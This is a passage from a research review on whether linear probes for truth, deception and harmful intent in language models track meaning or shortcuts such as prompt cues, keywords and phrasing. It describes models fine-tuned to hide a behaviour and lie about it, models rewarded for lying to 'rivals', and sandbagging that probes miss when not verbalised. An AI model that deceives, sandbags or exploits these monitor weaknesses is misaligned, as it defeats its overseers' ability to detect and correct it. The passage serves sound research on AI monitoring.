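In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing and tells it to protect the company, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about faults in the 737 MAX's software. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On the part of the MASK benchmark that includes this example, the standard probe had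 an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697, but the researchers chose it after seeing every probe's results on that test.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed lies with lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told because a scenario gave it an incentive. For the instructed examples, the label came from the prompt. For the spontaneous ones, another language model judged whether each reply was deceptive.

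| Trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Part of the drop to 0.918 reflects a harder test, since even the probe trained on spontaneous deception scored only 0.981 on it. Luikham suggests that the judge's noisier labels may have kept the other probe from relying on features of one setting. The 0.918 is also evidence against a purely verbal shortcut, because the probe with that score was trained on the last token of the prompt, before any reply existed, and still worked on the replies of a model that nobody had told to lie.

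Its success didn't extend to telling fabrications, omissions and honest replies apart. A probe trained on instructed examples to do this recognised 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions. It recognised 99.5% of the honest replies, so it was labelling most of the deceptive ones honest too.

Lies that come from training may be even harder to detect. Cooney fine-tuned versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide some behaviour and deny it when asked, even though nothing in the prompt tells them to lie. One model assumes that the user is a woman, uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, and then denies having any information about the user's gender. Cooney verified that the denial was a lie by checking the model's written reasoning, where it openly states its belief.

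Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so 0.5 is chance. On instructed lies by the original models, the detectors that use activations or word probabilities had medians of 0.81 to 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and an older method based on word probabilities fell to about 0.5. They could have fallen because they relied on the instruction or because fine-tuning changed the activations, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

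### Ally or rival

Jayabahu studied the ambiguity in a game small enough to list every label. The prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, such as the setting of an access flag. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The task prescribes the true value for an ally and the opposite value for a rival, so one word changes the prescribed answer:

| User | True value | Prescribed answer |
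|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model replies with a single letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't get the answer by predicting a particular letter. The probe predicts the true value from the activation at the last token of the prompt. This differs slightly from an ordinary truth probe, which classifies a finished statement as true or false.

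The true value and the prescribed answer always match on ally trials, so training on either label gives the same probe. That probe can't predict both labels correctly on rival trials, where they are always opposites.

Its two AUROCs on rival trials must in fact add up to one. Let s₁ be the score of a random rival trial whose true value is 1, and s₀ the score of one whose true value is 0. As a probe for the true value, its AUROC is

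P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the trials whose true value is 0, so the same scores give

P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The first score is higher than the second, lower, or equal, so the probabilities of these three cases add up to one, and so do the AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth on these trials therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

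Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered every rival falsely in the test. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true value could still be decoded from them. The first probe's low score therefore does not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

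As with "not", the word "rival" alone can't explain the reversal, because every rival trial contains it. Jayabahu compares the prescribed answer to Bürger and colleagues' flipping direction.

The true value equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "user is a rival" can reproduce that pattern in all four rows of the table, so the mixed probe must be using something else in the activations. It is also not just the ally probe with its sign reversed.

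A shared label doesn't determine whether a probe ranks the rival trials correctly or in reverse. Two other models, trained with the same kind of reward, learned to give all rivals the same answer regardless of the true value. Probes trained on their ally trials ranked the rival trials largely correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In the models where the ranking reversed, it reversed only in later layers, much as in Mallen and colleagues' experiments.

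Jayabahu showed the same thing without any extra training of the model. The experiment used 15 different wordings to instruct Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals. For one wording, a probe trained on ally trials with that wording and a probe trained under a reference wording both identified the value on every held-out ally trial, so testing on ally trials could not distinguish them. On the same rival trials, the probe trained with that wording had an AUROC of 0.080, while the probe trained under the reference wording had an AUROC of 0.986.

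Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) faced a related ambiguity in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* They told models to judge statements either correctly or incorrectly, and found that probes could predict the instructed answer in both cases. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction. When the instruction is to answer incorrectly, the instructed answer is the truth reversed, so a truth probe with its sign flipped could make the same predictions.

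Jayabahu cautions that the improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 can't be credited entirely to separating the two labels. The mixed probe had labelled rival trials, but it also had about twice as many training examples, 700 against roughly 350, and there was no comparison with equal amounts of data. Mixed training also needs known examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may not have.

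A more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy of that text. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed probe was already perfect by layer 4. A harder version of the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for deriving the value from them. On an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it was reading a result the model had worked out. But no model lied reliably in that version, so the most striking result remains untested there. Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance isn't enough to show that the model no longer represents the truth, not that perfect aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported.

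### True answers under a false persona

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether existing probes depend on such cues. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer factual questions both as an ordinary helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs. The characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. After human review, the dataset contained 8,916 replies to 1,486 questions, with equal numbers of true and false replies.

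In this form the data have the familiar flaw that the prompt gives the answer away, because every false reply follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version in which both replies follow the persona prompt, so the prompt no longer reveals which reply is true. After "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", for example, the model may reply that the Moon landing took place on a film set or that it was real. However, the true reply is out of character, so the model is less likely to produce it than the false one, and it follows the instruction less closely.

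To examine these influences separately, they built three confounder tests:

| Test | Example | What goes with the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz gives a point for each wrong answer, and the earlier answers are mostly wrong | The model finds it more probable |
| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so | It matches Nora's belief |
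| Compliance | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]" | It follows the formatting instruction |

They evaluated eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The version based on Marks and Tegmark's and Bürger and colleagues' work is a truth probe, trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. The second version puts the same statements into a chat. The others are lie or deception probes. They include Cooney's, which asks the model "Did you lie?" after its reply and uses the activation at its answer, and one trained on DolusChat, a large set by Cundy and Gleave (2025) that pairs a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues in the last row:

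| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Paired instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
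| "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes looked useful with their own prompts. Under the shared persona prompt, the paired-instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and Cooney's probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Moving replies to a prompt that didn't produce them can't fully explain these drops, because the two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues put both replies after the assistant prompt instead.

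All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on the compliance test. The exception scored 0.956, but it had ranked the ordinary persona replies mostly backwards. The low scores mean that the other probes usually ranked a wrong answer in the requested brackets above a correct answer in different brackets. The answer that follows the instruction is probably also the more likely one, but likelihood alone can't explain the low scores, because several of these probes did very well on the likelihood test.

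The DolusChat result shows that giving both classes the same prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. That probe barely changed under the shared persona prompt, yet it had the lowest compliance score. In its training data, the truthful reply repeats information from the prompt and the dishonest reply contradicts it, so agreement with the prompt may still have predicted the label.

The truth probe's score of 0.070 is more surprising, because its training statements came with no instructions to obey or disobey. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the association comes from the language model. Developers train chat models to be honest, so a false statement is a kind of disobedience, and the activations may represent the two similarly. If so, a probe could learn to detect compliance from a training set in which the prompt never varies. But the finding depends on the model, since the same truth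 probe scored 0.050 on Gemma 3 and 0.514, about chance, on Gemma 4.

### Correct answers that disobey

For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues kept the affirmative and negated statements in a chat, added facts about chemical symbols, and turned statements into what they call forced-opposite questions. In one, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both possible replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The correct reply now breaks the instruction and is also the less likely one. The models give the instructed answer more than 99% of the two replies' combined probability.

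With only cities and Spanish words as topics, adding these questions raised the AUROC on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000, and from 0.885 to 0.975 under the shared persona prompt. The probe is still an ordinary logistic regression on one token's activation.

The probe's perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are partly a result of the design, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because they built the training data to break those two associations. The persona results are more informative, since the training set contained no personas. The probe scored at least 0.900 overall on personas for all three models, with and without the shared prompt. It did worst on fictional characters, reaching only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

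A probe can pass all three confounder tests and still fail with personas. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Something else, or a combination of the three tested features that the tests don't reproduce, must be reversing its ranking. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of undiscovered confounders.

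The label "lie" is also open to dispute. Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even when it fits the character the model is playing, because a false medical claim can harm a user whether or not the model was acting. But a user who asks the model to play a flat-earther isn't deceived when it says the Earth is flat, and Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers would want a deception probe to leave harmless role-play alone. On that view, deception probes get some of their low scores because they have a different target, not because they are defective.

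The objection is weaker against truth probes, which should classify a claim the same way whoever is speaking. But the persona data can't show whether a successful probe tracks truth or the assistant's usual beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly, so the two labels always match in the remaining replies.

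## Testing a probe with word counts and edited text

On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe passed all three confounder tests but still ranked the persona replies backwards. A confounder test checks only the feature it was designed for, so researchers have to guess the right feature first. If that feature might be a word, they can avoid some of the guessing by counting how often each word appears in statements labelled true and in those labelled false. They can then change the words that appear more often in true statements and see whether the probe's scores change. These tests need only the labelled text and a way to get scores from the probe, so people who can't inspect its weights can still run them.

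### Counting words in the labels

The cheapest test comes before anyone trains a probe. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistic for deciding whether a word accompanies one label more often than chance would explain. For a word that occurs in n statements, of which a fraction p̂ are true, it is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the fraction one would expect if the word carried no information, which is 0.5 in a balanced set. The denominator is the standard deviation that p̂ would have if the labels were random, so z says how many standard deviations the word is from being uninformative. In the invented geography dataset, "officially" occurs in 100 statements and 90 of them are true:

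z = (0.9 − 0.5) / √(0.25/100) = 0.4/0.05 = 8

To find words that accompany falsehood, one repeats the calculation with the fraction of false statements.

A dataset contains thousands of different words, and a few will look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With a level of 0.01 and the 28,000 words in one of their datasets, a word needs a z of about 5. In a balanced set with two labels, the threshold works out as follows:

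| Statements containing the word | Share that must be true |
|---|---|
| 25 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 74.8% |
| 1,000 | 57.8% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% |

"Officially" is well past the threshold. A word that occurs in fewer than 25 statements can't reach it even if all of them are true.

Gardner and colleagues also model how such associations arise. Suppose a compiler draws statements from an unbiased pool but, with probability r, discards each false statement containing the word. Of the remaining statements with the word, a fraction 1/(2 − r) are true. A compiler who discarded eight out of nine false statements with "officially" would produce the 90% in the example. Collecting more statements in the same way doesn't help, because the fraction stays at 90% while z keeps growing and would reach 16 with 400 occurrences.

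A high z is therefore evidence that an association is real, not that it is strong. If r is only 0.1, about 52.6% of the statements with the word are true, and detecting this takes roughly 9,000 occurrences. Weak associations can still affect a classifier. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a classifier trained on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may imply or contradict the other. The probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher, depending on the label, for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words included ordinary ones such as "for" and "to". On a dataset about a hundredth the size, the gap was 2 points.

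The same test would work on a truth probe. A single word is neither true nor false, so a probe that scores "officially" far above other adverbs is responding to something other than truth. Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a classifier treats the word in a sentence.

Their statistic depends on the strong assumption that, in a language-understanding task, every association between a single word and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, since it can also occur in a sarcastic one. The assumption is easy to accept for truth, because nearly any word can occur in both true and false claims. It is harder to accept for harmful requests, because the word "bomb" in a prompt is some evidence that the request is dangerous, even though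 history students use it too. Most of the experiments that edit a probe's input concern harmful requests, so this difference affects how much we can learn from them about truth probes.

A low z doesn't rule out shortcuts in a dataset either. The word "not" never occurs in a set of affirmative statements about cities, so it has no z, yet probes trained on such statements ranked negated ones backwards. The statistic also covers only one word at a time, while a probe can use several together.

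In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested whether combinations of common words predict if a text is labeled true. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on only the 40 most frequent words, excluding stop-words such as "the". They compared it with random guesses that follow the overall proportions of the labels. The words were unrealistically good predictors in six collections of short claims and in six of the nine collections of longer texts. In a set of tweets called TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labeled false, and only the labels for tweets mentioning Trump vary more. Tweets containing "pfizer" or "michigan" are consistently labeled false, and those containing "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labeled true.

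No probe was involved, but a truth probe trained on those tweets could score well by recognising names. The check would find "officially", which occurs in half the geography statements. It could miss words outside the top 40, as well as "not", which standard stop-word lists often include.

Thibault and colleagues also asked whether the texts contain enough information to judge the claims. For example, "The senator said the earth is flat" can't be judged without knowing which senator is meant. Eight human annotators and an AI system examined claims from 29 datasets, and each found at least half of the claims impossible to assess without a web search. A probe that is accurate on such claims is unlikely to be relying on knowledge of the facts, because the text doesn't identify them.

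Word counts can also guide the writing of a dataset. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe that recognises conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o for examples, the results relied too much on particular words. They instead generated situations first and conversations second, then used a word-count classifier to remove examples dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial". This helped only partly, as the finished probe still sometimes underrated serious situations that contained a phrase like "minor wound".

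### Comparing the probe with a word classifier

If the counts turn up suspicious words, the next step is to test how well words alone predict the labels by training a classifier on the text of the same examples, without activations, and comparing its score with the probe's. A common choice is Naive Bayes, which adds up a contribution from each word. The contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in one class to its frequency in the other. In the geography dataset, "officially" would contribute log(90/10), or about 2.2, towards "true", assuming the two classes contain equally many words. The method can also count n-grams, which are short runs of adjacent words.

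*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that detect harmful prompts with naive Bayes classifiers based on words and n-grams. Each dataset combined a collection of harmful prompts with a collection of ordinary ones, and 20% of the prompts were held out for testing. The probes, which used the activation at the last token, were more than 98% accurate for every model and pair of collections. Naive Bayes was between 84% and 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. In one comparison, probes reached 94% to 98% even at the first layer, where a model has done little processing.

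A match like this shows that a shortcut is available in the data, but not that the probe uses it. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a probe that reads only the truth coordinate is right 84.1% of the time in training, and one that reads only the word coordinate is right 88.2% of the time. Their scores are close even though the first probe ignores the word completely. Still, when counting words gets 95%, a probe's 98% is little evidence of whether it detects harm.

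A more informative comparison uses only the statements that the word classifier gets wrong. In the two-coordinate example, these are mostly the statements where the word doesn't match the truth, which make up a tenth of the data. Discriminant analysis is right on only 39.7% of that tenth, against 97.3% of the rest, while the truth-only probe is right on 84.1% of each group. This check requires only the held-out data, but that data must contain enough such statements, and they may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the word.

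It also helps to test both classifiers on a new domain. *How High Is 0.6?* did this by training a text classifier on number comparisons and testing it on Spanish translations, alongside the truth probes. Wang and colleagues compared probes with Naive Bayes only on held-out prompts from the training datasets. They also tested the probes, but not Naive Bayes, on new datasets, where the probes did poorly. Probes trained with one collection of forbidden questions caught between 0% and 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The models themselves had the necessary information, since the three that Wang and colleagues asked directly whether each HarmBench prompt was harmful were right at least 96.5% of the time.

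HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so an accuracy near zero means that the probes classified almost all of them as harmless. A misplaced cut-off could also explain this result.

Other probes clearly beat word statistics. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to predict what a user's request demands of an AI system. Each request has three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as a booking. They compared the probes with three text-only classifiers. One counted words and pairs of words, one also counted short strings of characters, and one used E5, a separate network that turns a sentence into a vector. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right. The ranges cover four language models for the probes and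 three classifiers for the text:

| | Ordinary requests | Requests with misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Text-only classifiers | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |

The misleading requests contain words that suggest the wrong label. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

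The probes beat the text-only classifiers by about 20 points or more on these requests, so they can't be using only the cues available to those classifiers. But they also scored 30 to 34 points lower on these requests than on ordinary ones, so a probe that beats a word classifier can still depend heavily on wording.

How heavily the probe relies on keywords varies between the three labels. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right on 67% of requests designed to mislead about processing and 97% of those designed to mislead about changing the world. The label for changing the world is defined by the verb in the request, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user plans to book one. Responding to a word is therefore partly the intended solution for this label.

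A probe's advantage over a word baseline can also depend on who wrote the test prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat a word baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

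### Deleting or swapping a suspected word

Editing a sentence can show how its wording affects a probe's score, but comparing scores on fixed text can't. Deleting "officially" from "Lima is officially the capital of Peru" leaves it true, so a truth probe's score should hardly change. Any edit shifts the activations a little, so the sensible comparison is with deleting another adverb that doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

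Deleting a word from every test statement and swapping it between the classes should produce different results. The table gives the expected AUROCs for the two-coordinate example, assuming the word shifts the activation equally in every sentence. "Swapped" means that every statement with the word loses it and every statement without it gains it.

| Probe | Unedited | Word deleted everywhere | Word swapped |
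|---|---|---|---|
| Truth coordinate only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Difference of means | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Word coordinate only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Deleting the keyword removes its contribution to the ranking but leaves any information about truth that the probe has captured, so deletion can lower the AUROC only to chance. Swapping the keyword makes it point to the wrong label and can reverse the ranking. Accuracy would exaggerate the damage from deletion. For discriminant analysis, accuracy falls from 91.6% to 68.5%, largely because most true statements now score below the old cut-off.

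McKenzie and colleagues found a case of this kind by hand. Their probe classified a question from someone who had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but classified it as low-stakes when they removed the word "emergency". Comparing overall scores could not have shown the effect of that word in that sentence. This is a single example from about 100 that they wrote to challenge the probe, so it doesn't show how often removing one word changes the classification. The deletion also changed the meaning slightly, since opening an emergency exit can set off an alarm.

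*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper on probes for malicious requests, reports a much larger effect. These probes often transfer almost perfectly between datasets, which people have taken as evidence that they detect intent. But when the researchers removed highly predictive words, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models. The researchers conclude that the probes rely on surface features instead of the meaning of the request.

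A score below 0.10 means the probe ranks more than nine out of ten pairs backwards, whereas a probe that relied only on the deleted words would fall to 0.5. The probe must therefore be responding to something that still distinguishes the two classes but now leads it to the wrong ranking. The malicious prompts may have lost their alarming words while the harmless ones kept a few, which would make the edit more like a swap than a deletion. Or the edit might have left gaps or odd phrasing that the probe scores as harmless. The edit clearly changed what the probe was using, but the reversal may be partly due to how the words were removed.

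Removing a keyword may also change the correct label. A request for instructions to build a bomb may no longer be harmful once it doesn't mention a bomb, and in that case the probe should give it a lower score. Deleting "officially" from a geography statement does not raise this problem.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the words

The reverse edit keeps the wording but changes the meaning, so a good probe should change its prediction. Reordering the words can even be enough to make a true sentence false. For example, "Peru's capital is Lima and Chile's is Santiago" becomes false if the two cities are swapped. A classifier that only counts single words gives both versions the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5. A probe that scores well on them must use information about how the words combine.

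*The Illusion of Intent* includes a test of this kind, using pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary, and reports that it reveals further weaknesses in ordinary probes. The researchers also propose training on such pairs, a method they call contrastive intent probing. In a pilot study, this made probes substantially more robust on same-vocabulary pairs than standard training did. The result is preliminary, and because the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of pair, it doesn't yet show that they are free of other shortcuts.

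Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the prompts' structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then took probes they had trained on the original harmful prompts and a set of ordinary ones, and applied them to the edited prompts.

The correct label for every cleaned prompt is "harmless", and the probes were right only 8% to 37% of the time. A probe with 24% accuracy still flags 76% of these prompts as harmful, although the dangerous words are gone. A probe that only looked for words such as "bomb" would have stopped flagging them, so the results suggest that the probes relied on something else in the prompts, probably their format.

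To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the phrasing. Converted into the share of harmless prompts that the probes wrongly flagged, the results were:

| Model | Source of the prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
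| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The paraphrased prompts mean roughly the same as the cleaned ones, so most of the false alarms must have come from how the prompts were phrased. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the probes use a shortcut, and the shortcut is broader than a keyword.

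However, Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless versions, so the table can't distinguish a probe that recognises harmful prompts solely by their original phrasing from one that combines phrasing with meaning. The first would miss paraphrased harmful prompts, while the second would still catch some of them. The cleaning could also have left traces of the original. GPT-4o was told to use replacements that sound or look similar, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, and a language model might well process "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder".

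Single words also affected the probes. Wang and colleagues tested them on the safe part of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes similar false alarms, including on harmless discussions of video game strategy. It also points out that if a probe responds mainly to a narrow set of striking words, a harmful exchange that avoids them may never reach the cut-off.

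*Linear Probes Transfer* warns that a cut-off set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, so some of the false alarms on innocent questions may come from the cut-off. Reporting AUROC alongside them would show how many.

Anyone who builds an edited test set should count its words again, because editing can create new associations. Gardner and colleagues work out how this depends on the edit sensitivity s, the probability that an edit changes the label. Suppose editors revise the geography statements and leave "officially" where it is. Among the edited statements that contain the word, the fraction that are true is

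0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s

If every edit changes the label, s is 1 and the fraction is 10%, which reverses the original association. If half of the edits change it, the fraction is 50% and the word carries no information about the label. A probe that relies on the word should clearly fail on the reversed set, while the neutral set shows how well the probe does without the word's help.

Gardner and colleagues recommend aiming for a sensitivity of about a half, and two existing collections of edited text partly support this. For a set of yes-or-no questions, the median sensitivity across words was 0.43, and almost no words in the edited version had a suspicious association with the label. For film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the edited version had about as many suspicious words as the original. The formula assumes that edits to different words are independent of each other and of the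 label, which Gardner and colleagues say human editors can't achieve in practice.

### When an edit removes real evidence

A drop in a probe's score after an edit is ambiguous if the edit removes evidence the probe could legitimately use. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* illustrates this with probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

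They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words, so that there was nothing to filter:

| Behaviour | AUROC on unfiltered text | AUROC on models that don't verbalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The sandbagging probes performed at chance once the model's text no longer revealed the sandbagging. This matters if probes are meant to detect what the text doesn't show. But a model's written statement that it intends to answer wrongly is excellent evidence of sandbagging, so a probe can legitimately respond to it. A system prompt that orders the behaviour is closer to a shortcut because, as with instructions to lie, it can predict the label whether or not the model obeys. A single figure for the drop in performance doesn't show how much comes from losing each kind of text. The specially trained models don't resolve this either,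 since the extra training may have changed their activations in other ways.

The filtering method also affects the result. Text that the probe skips still influences later tokens through attention unless researchers delete it and rerun the model.

Truth probes have a related problem with unfamiliar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements in ways that should preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match. The study covered ten language models and four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

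To measure how unfamiliar a statement is to a model, they used its perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the earlier ones. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

With Llama 3.1 8B and Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, both linear and non-linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96. As the alterations raised the perplexity, the AUROC fell, and so did the score for asking the model directly whether a statement was true. The pattern was broadly the same on the other datasets and in most of the models, though its strength varied a great deal. In one comparison, the decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B and very slight for Gemma 3 4B. Translation was an exception,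 because it lowered the AUROC considerably without raising the perplexity.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered version of the data, so no probe was tested on a kind of wording it hadn't seen in training. The figures therefore show that even probes trained on the altered text were worse at separating true from false statements in it, not that a probe depends on the exact wording it was trained on. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself is tied to familiar phrasing.

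Part of the decline probably has a simpler explanation, which is that typos remove information from the text. Enough typos can make a city's name unrecognisable, so the model can't identify the city the statement is about. Errors of this kind don't show a flaw in the probe or a gap in the model's knowledge. Typos could also hide wording cues that had helped the original probes, so some of the 0.96 may never have reflected truth. Haller and colleagues found that the AUROC declined about as fast on exam questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, which makes a simple lack of knowledge an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out damaged text.

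Training a new probe on edited statements can show why an old probe fails on them. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues trained the same kind of non-linear probe on negated statements, and it separated true from false as well as it had on the originals. The activations therefore still carried the information, and the old classifier failed because of what it had learned. The same comparison would help with any edit. If a fixed probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.60 after someone rewords the test statements, a probe trained on reworded statements might reach 0.90. In that case, lost or damaged evidence might explain 5 points of the drop, and the other 30 come from the fixed probe's dependence on the old wording.

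## Finding the shortcut in the probe's direction

Counting words and editing text require only labels and scores. A researcher who also has the probe's weights and the model's activations can use methods that look for the word in the probe's direction. Some of these methods work even if the researcher doesn't already suspect a particular word, but each can give a misleading result.

### Scores for each token

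A linear probe turns one activation into one score, so a researcher can apply it to every token in a text, not just the last. Researchers often display the scores as colours over the words. Some deception probes already score text token by token. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), the probe scores each token of a reply, including any written reasoning, and the average is the score for the whole reply. The individual scores show which tokens raised the average. If "officially" has the highest score in many true statements, the probe may be using that word as a shortcut.

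A word's high score may come from earlier tokens rather than the word itself, because attention adds information from those tokens to the word's activation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives token scores for two examples that differ only in whether the system prompt sets a deceptive or an honest persona. The replies use the same words, so any difference between their scores must come from the prompt.

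The opposite mistake is also possible, because a word can raise a later token's score without scoring high itself. Scores in the middle of a sentence may also mean little if the probe was trained only on activations at full stops.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced how a word can affect a later token. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, older model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted an actor's name in about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one name in positive reviews and another in negative ones. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the name planted in negative reviews replaced the original names.

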